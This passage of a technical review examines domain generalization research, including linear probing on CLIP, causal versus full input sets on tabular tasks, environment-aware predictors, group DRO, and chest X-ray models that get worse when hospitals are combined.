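Image classifiers now often start from a large pretrained network such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions. The simplest way to use one is linear probing, which keeps the network fixed and fits a linear classifier to its features, here on the pooled data. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that when the pretrained network is strong, other leading methods often lose almost all their advantage over linear probing or do worse than it. The paper's own method still clearly outperformed linear probing. On PACS, Zhu and colleagues reached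 98.6% accuracy with linear probing on a large CLIP model, the same as the best specialised method they list.

Some results still favour combining environments in ways other than pooling. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), CLIP averaged 70.3% on five standard datasets without further training, 74.3% with pooled training, and 79.0% when models trained on the separate environments were merged. This merging method is related to the averaged fit. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reviews the wider literature and similarly concludes that many specialised methods do not consistently beat pooled training under fair selection, but that ensembles often do.

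These scores may exaggerate how well the models handle new environments. If CLIP's pretraining data included many sketches, holding out the sketches in PACS does not make them new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticised DomainBed for its treatment of pretrained weights, and *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the problem of leaked test data for CLIP. Existing methods for robust fine-tuning did much worse on test data chosen to be less familiar to CLIP. The same paper warns that forcing a pretrained network to ignore the environment can make it lose useful features. Tests on tables of medical or census records mostly avoid the leakage problem, because the models are usually trained from scratch.

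### Causal inputs on 16 tabular tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether predictors that use only causes of the outcome generalize better to a new environment, as the argument for invariance-based methods implies. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark.

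For each task, they sorted the inputs by hand, drawing on published research, government sources and a doctor's advice. They counted an input as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set, the arguably causal inputs, also included those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may affect them too. They counted inputs that are almost certainly consequences of the outcome as anti-causal.

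In predicting diabetes, for example, the environments are racial groups and there are 25 inputs. Four are causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set has 17 inputs, including obesity and diet. These affect the risk of diabetes, but people may also change them after a diagnosis. The six anti-causal inputs include high blood pressure and heart disease.

Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, neural networks, group DRO, IRM and other methods, with 50 tuning trials each. They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on validation data from the training environments. They then compared the sets of inputs, using the best combinations of accuracy inside and outside those environments that any method achieved with each set.

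In all 16 tasks, predictors using all inputs had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both inside and outside the training environments. Predictors using the arguably causal inputs did at least as well as those using only the causal inputs in every task. In seven tasks, predictors restricted to causal inputs did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

In seven tasks, predictors using all inputs also lost significantly less accuracy in the move to a new environment than causal predictors did. Causal predictors lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where the causal predictor again gave everyone the same answer. In all five tasks with anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment.

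Methods designed to find invariant relations did not change the result. Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM and four related methods, but these methods did not beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs in any of them. ICP identified possible causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results.

They also removed causal inputs one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of inputs per task to check whether misclassified inputs could explain the finding. The only exception was a task predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new environment, but that skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so the exception does not favour causal predictors.

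The causal sets were often very small (five of 7,491 inputs for hospital mortality), whereas the theory assumes that a predictor has all of the outcome's direct causes. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on TableShift tasks with the inputs sorted the same way. In new environments, boosted trees averaged 69.9% accuracy with the causal inputs, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all inputs. A pooled neural network averaged 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Leaving out probable causes therefore lowered accuracy by four to seven points, while leaving out only the other inputs made almost no difference. These averages come from five random choices of settings, without tuning, so differences of half a point mean little. The tests are good evidence against discarding an input because its causal role is uncertain, but weaker evidence that inputs with no plausible causal role add much.

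### The dispute over unstable causes

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object that Nastl and Hardt never checked whether the supposedly causal inputs had a stable relation to the outcome. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full predictors. In the income task, place of birth and race count as causes, but their relation to income differed strongly between environments. In the insurance task, the same was true of age and of difficulties with memory or eyesight. Many inputs outside the causal sets had almost the same relation to the outcome in every environment. A predictor using all inputs could draw on these stable ones, so its success is unsurprising.

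A simulation illustrates when the opposite happens. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise,

with s = 1 in training. A regression on all inputs predicts better in a new environment if s is still 1, and a regression on x alone predicts better if s is −1. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the full regression adds (1 − s)²‖b‖² to the unavoidable error and the restricted one adds s²‖b‖². Dropping the unstable inputs therefore pays only once their effect falls below half its training value, the same condition as for the invariant fit against the pooled one in the three-environment example. Machlanski and colleagues call x causal and the r inputs non-causal, but both enter the equation that produces y. Strictly, the simulation shows the benefit of stable inputs, not of causal ones.

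The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nastl and Hardt say their results show that the assumptions of causal theory seldom hold in such data, and do not contradict the theory itself. Machlanski and colleagues attribute the unstable relations to misclassified inputs or missing variables, either of which violates those assumptions. They would prefer to check stability before selecting inputs. IRM and ICP try to do roughly that, and neither helped in these tasks.

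In the version of *When Shift Happens* for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Reddy and colleagues argue that shifts in missing variables explain both why pooled training performs well and why using all inputs helps. The paper's slides, titled *When Shifts Happen*, compare three ways of training.

| Accuracy | Training environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
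| Pooled neural network | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.5% | 79.6% |
| IRM | 67.7% | 65.5% |

IRM lost slightly less accuracy than the others in new environments, but it started 16 points below the pooled network. The 2025 preprint gives lower accuracies for new environments, averaged over eight tasks without tuning, but in the same order: 73.3%, 72.3% and 64.9%. Pooled boosted trees did better than all three in those tests, with 77.0%.

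Reddy and colleagues also give a theorem on how much information a prediction can carry about the outcome when a missing variable shifts. They conclude that a predictor should learn a separate relation for each environment. However, the proof combines an inequality implying that the inputs are at least as informative about the outcome when the environment is known with another implying that they are no more informative. Both can hold only if knowing the environment doesn't change how informative the inputs are, so the theorem covers very few cases.

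Their simulation supports the advice better. It has a reversed slope, as in the earlier two-hospital example, and pooling, IRM and group DRO all get the direction wrong. The regression recovers the right direction when it also receives the mean, spread and quantiles of the input in each environment.

### Telling the predictor about its environment

Zhu and colleagues develop this idea in a paper previously titled *A Tale of Two ERMs*. They train two predictors on the same pooled data. The first uses only a patient's inputs x, and the second also uses a description m of the environment, such as the type of hospital or a sample of its patients' inputs without outcomes. Both are trained to minimise the average error, so the second still relies on pooling. To make predictions in a new environment, the second predictor needs that environment's m but no outcomes from it.

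Suppose there are two equally common types of hospital, and m reveals the type. For every patient, one of two outcomes has a probability of 90%. The likelier outcome is the same at both types of hospital for 70% of patients and differs between them for the other 30%. The best predictor that uses m is wrong 10% of the time. Without m, the best predictor is wrong 10% of the time for the first group and 50% of the time for the second, so its overall error rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%.

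The general theorem concerns any problem in which the most likely outcome always leads the next by a probability of at least γ. Let ε be the chance that two descriptions drawn at random for the same patient lead to different best predictions. Knowing m then lowers the lowest achievable error rate by at least

γε/2.

In the example, γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.15, which guarantees a reduction of 6 points. The actual reduction is 12.

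If a single classifier is best in every environment, m cannot lower the best achievable error. Such a classifier always exists under covariate shift. Zhu and colleagues believe this explains why pooled training is so hard to beat on image benchmarks, where a dog has the same label in a photograph as in a sketch.

One classifier can also be optimal in every environment under conditional shift. If a type of patient has a 60% risk of readmission at one hospital and 90% at another, "readmitted" is the best guess at both, so a classifier loses no accuracy by ignoring the shift. But a regression that predicts the pooled risk of 75% has a regret of 0.0225 at each hospital. Most of the benchmarks in this section measure accuracy, so they probably make pooled training look safer than it would be for regression.

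Using m can improve a predictor that is too simple, even when the same relation holds in every environment. In the earlier example with y = x², a linear regression improves if it is given the environment as an input. The benefit disappears once the class of predictors is flexible enough to fit the curve.

The experiments follow this pattern.

| Task | Description of the environment | Without it | With it |
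|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment labels by individual annotators | Annotator's profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star ratings by new reviewers | 20 other reviews, without ratings | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, small DINOv2 network | Name of the style | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| PACS, large CLIP network | Name of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

In the first task, each annotator is an environment, and annotators often disagree about the same sentence. Group DRO reached 49.1% and IRM 48.1%, no better than the pooled fit. The jump to 90.5% is surprisingly large for a profile of facts such as age and the region where a person grew up. But a detailed profile can identify an individual, so if the same people labelled the training and test sentences, the model could have learned their personal habits. The main text does not say whether the test annotators were new. If they were not, the result applies to sampled environments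 and is weak evidence about new ones.

The review task has no such ambiguity, because none of its 1,334 test reviewers appear in the training data. With 1,252 reviewers in the training set, the description raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average and by 1.3 points for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The gain is modest, about the size of the variation between runs of the pooled fit.

With few environments, the predictor has little data for learning how an environment's description relates to its regression. In the three-environment example, a mark identifying the third environment would let the predictor remove all regret in training, where the pooled fit's regret averages 0.5. But from one marked environment, the predictor cannot learn whether the next one with the same mark will be similar. A predictor that uses descriptions can also extrapolate badly, as Zuo and Wang's flexible income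 regression did in Alaska.

### New environments and new mixtures of old groups

Group DRO has performed much better when the test data contain groups seen in training but in new proportions, which is the kind of change its guarantee covers. In Waterbirds, a typical dataset, land birds and water birds mostly appear against a matching background, and the score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. All four occur in training, though two are rare.

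Jeong and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on eight datasets, most of them of this kind. It averaged 57.6% for the pooled fit, 56.2% for IRM and 67.4% for group DRO. Simply giving rare groups more weight did slightly better than group DRO, at 68.7%, so most of the benefit seems to come from rebalancing the groups rather than from minimizing the largest group error.

The paper's own method, multi-expert DRO, shares one network between environments but gives each environment its own output layer, or expert. Training minimises the sum of the experts' errors in their own environments plus a multiple of the largest error that any expert makes in any environment, so each expert must also predict well in the other environments. For a new case, the method averages the experts' outputs. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 69.5%, compared with 67.8% for group DRO with the same number of output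 layers, so the extra layers alone explain little of the gain.

The method also did better than ordinary group DRO in WILDS's new environments. It reached 87.8% for tumour tissue, against 84.2% for the pretrained pooled fit, and an F1 score of 31.5 for the animals, against 31.0. For wealth, its correlation was 0.80 on average and 0.49 in the worst group, against 0.78 and 0.45 for the pooled fit. These leads over pooled training are at most about as large as the variation between runs, and the pooled results come from earlier publications. Worst-case training went from clearly worse than pooling to level with it or slightly better. The adjusted random forests on Californian counties and anchor regression in intensive care had similarly small and uneven gains.

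Tuning can change such comparisons more than the choice of method does. In one of Jeong and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, which follows an older protocol with a very strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy is 23.5% for the pooled fit and 84.1% for group DRO. In another, which follows a benchmark's standard procedure, it is 69.1% for the pooled fit and 78.6% for group DRO. Group DRO's advantage is therefore 60.6 points in the first experiment and 9.5 in the second.

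How well the methods do depends just as much on which environments the benchmark includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) examines a set of coloured digits in which colour is positively correlated with the label in two environments and negatively correlated in a third. Standard methods do badly when the third is held out for testing. Adding a training environment with a weaker positive correlation did not solve the problem, but adding one with a negative correlation brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median.

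Nastl and Hardt found in simulations that causal predictors do better only after a strong shift, and apparently none of their 16 real tasks contains a shift that strong. The evidence for pooling therefore comes from shifts that researchers happen to have collected, and few of those reverse a relation that held in all of the training data.

### When another hospital lowers accuracy

Adding an environment usually helps, but it can make a predictor worse, as adding Puerto Rican records did for Washington in the income-prediction test. The clearest medical evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang, Puli and Ranganath combined four public datasets in pairs and trained models to detect various conditions. In 43% of cases, a model trained on two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both than a model trained on only one of them.

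They attribute the harm to marks in the images that reveal the hospital. Suppose that half of the patients at hospital A are sick, and 90% at hospital B. At both hospitals, a sign on the X-ray appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. A model trained at A predicts sickness when the sign is present, so it is right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy at either hospital.

After B's images join the training data, the model can recognise the hospital and take account of how common the disease is there. A patient at B without the sign is still sick with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, so the model classifies everyone at B as sick. Its accuracy at B rises from 80% to 90%, but its accuracy for healthy patients there falls from 80% to zero. Adding the second hospital therefore raises average accuracy but sharply lowers accuracy for the worst group.

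In this example, giving equal weight to the sick and the healthy at each hospital makes the model follow the sign again, but lowers average accuracy at B by ten points. Compton and colleagues found that balancing the real data this way helped in some cases but not all.
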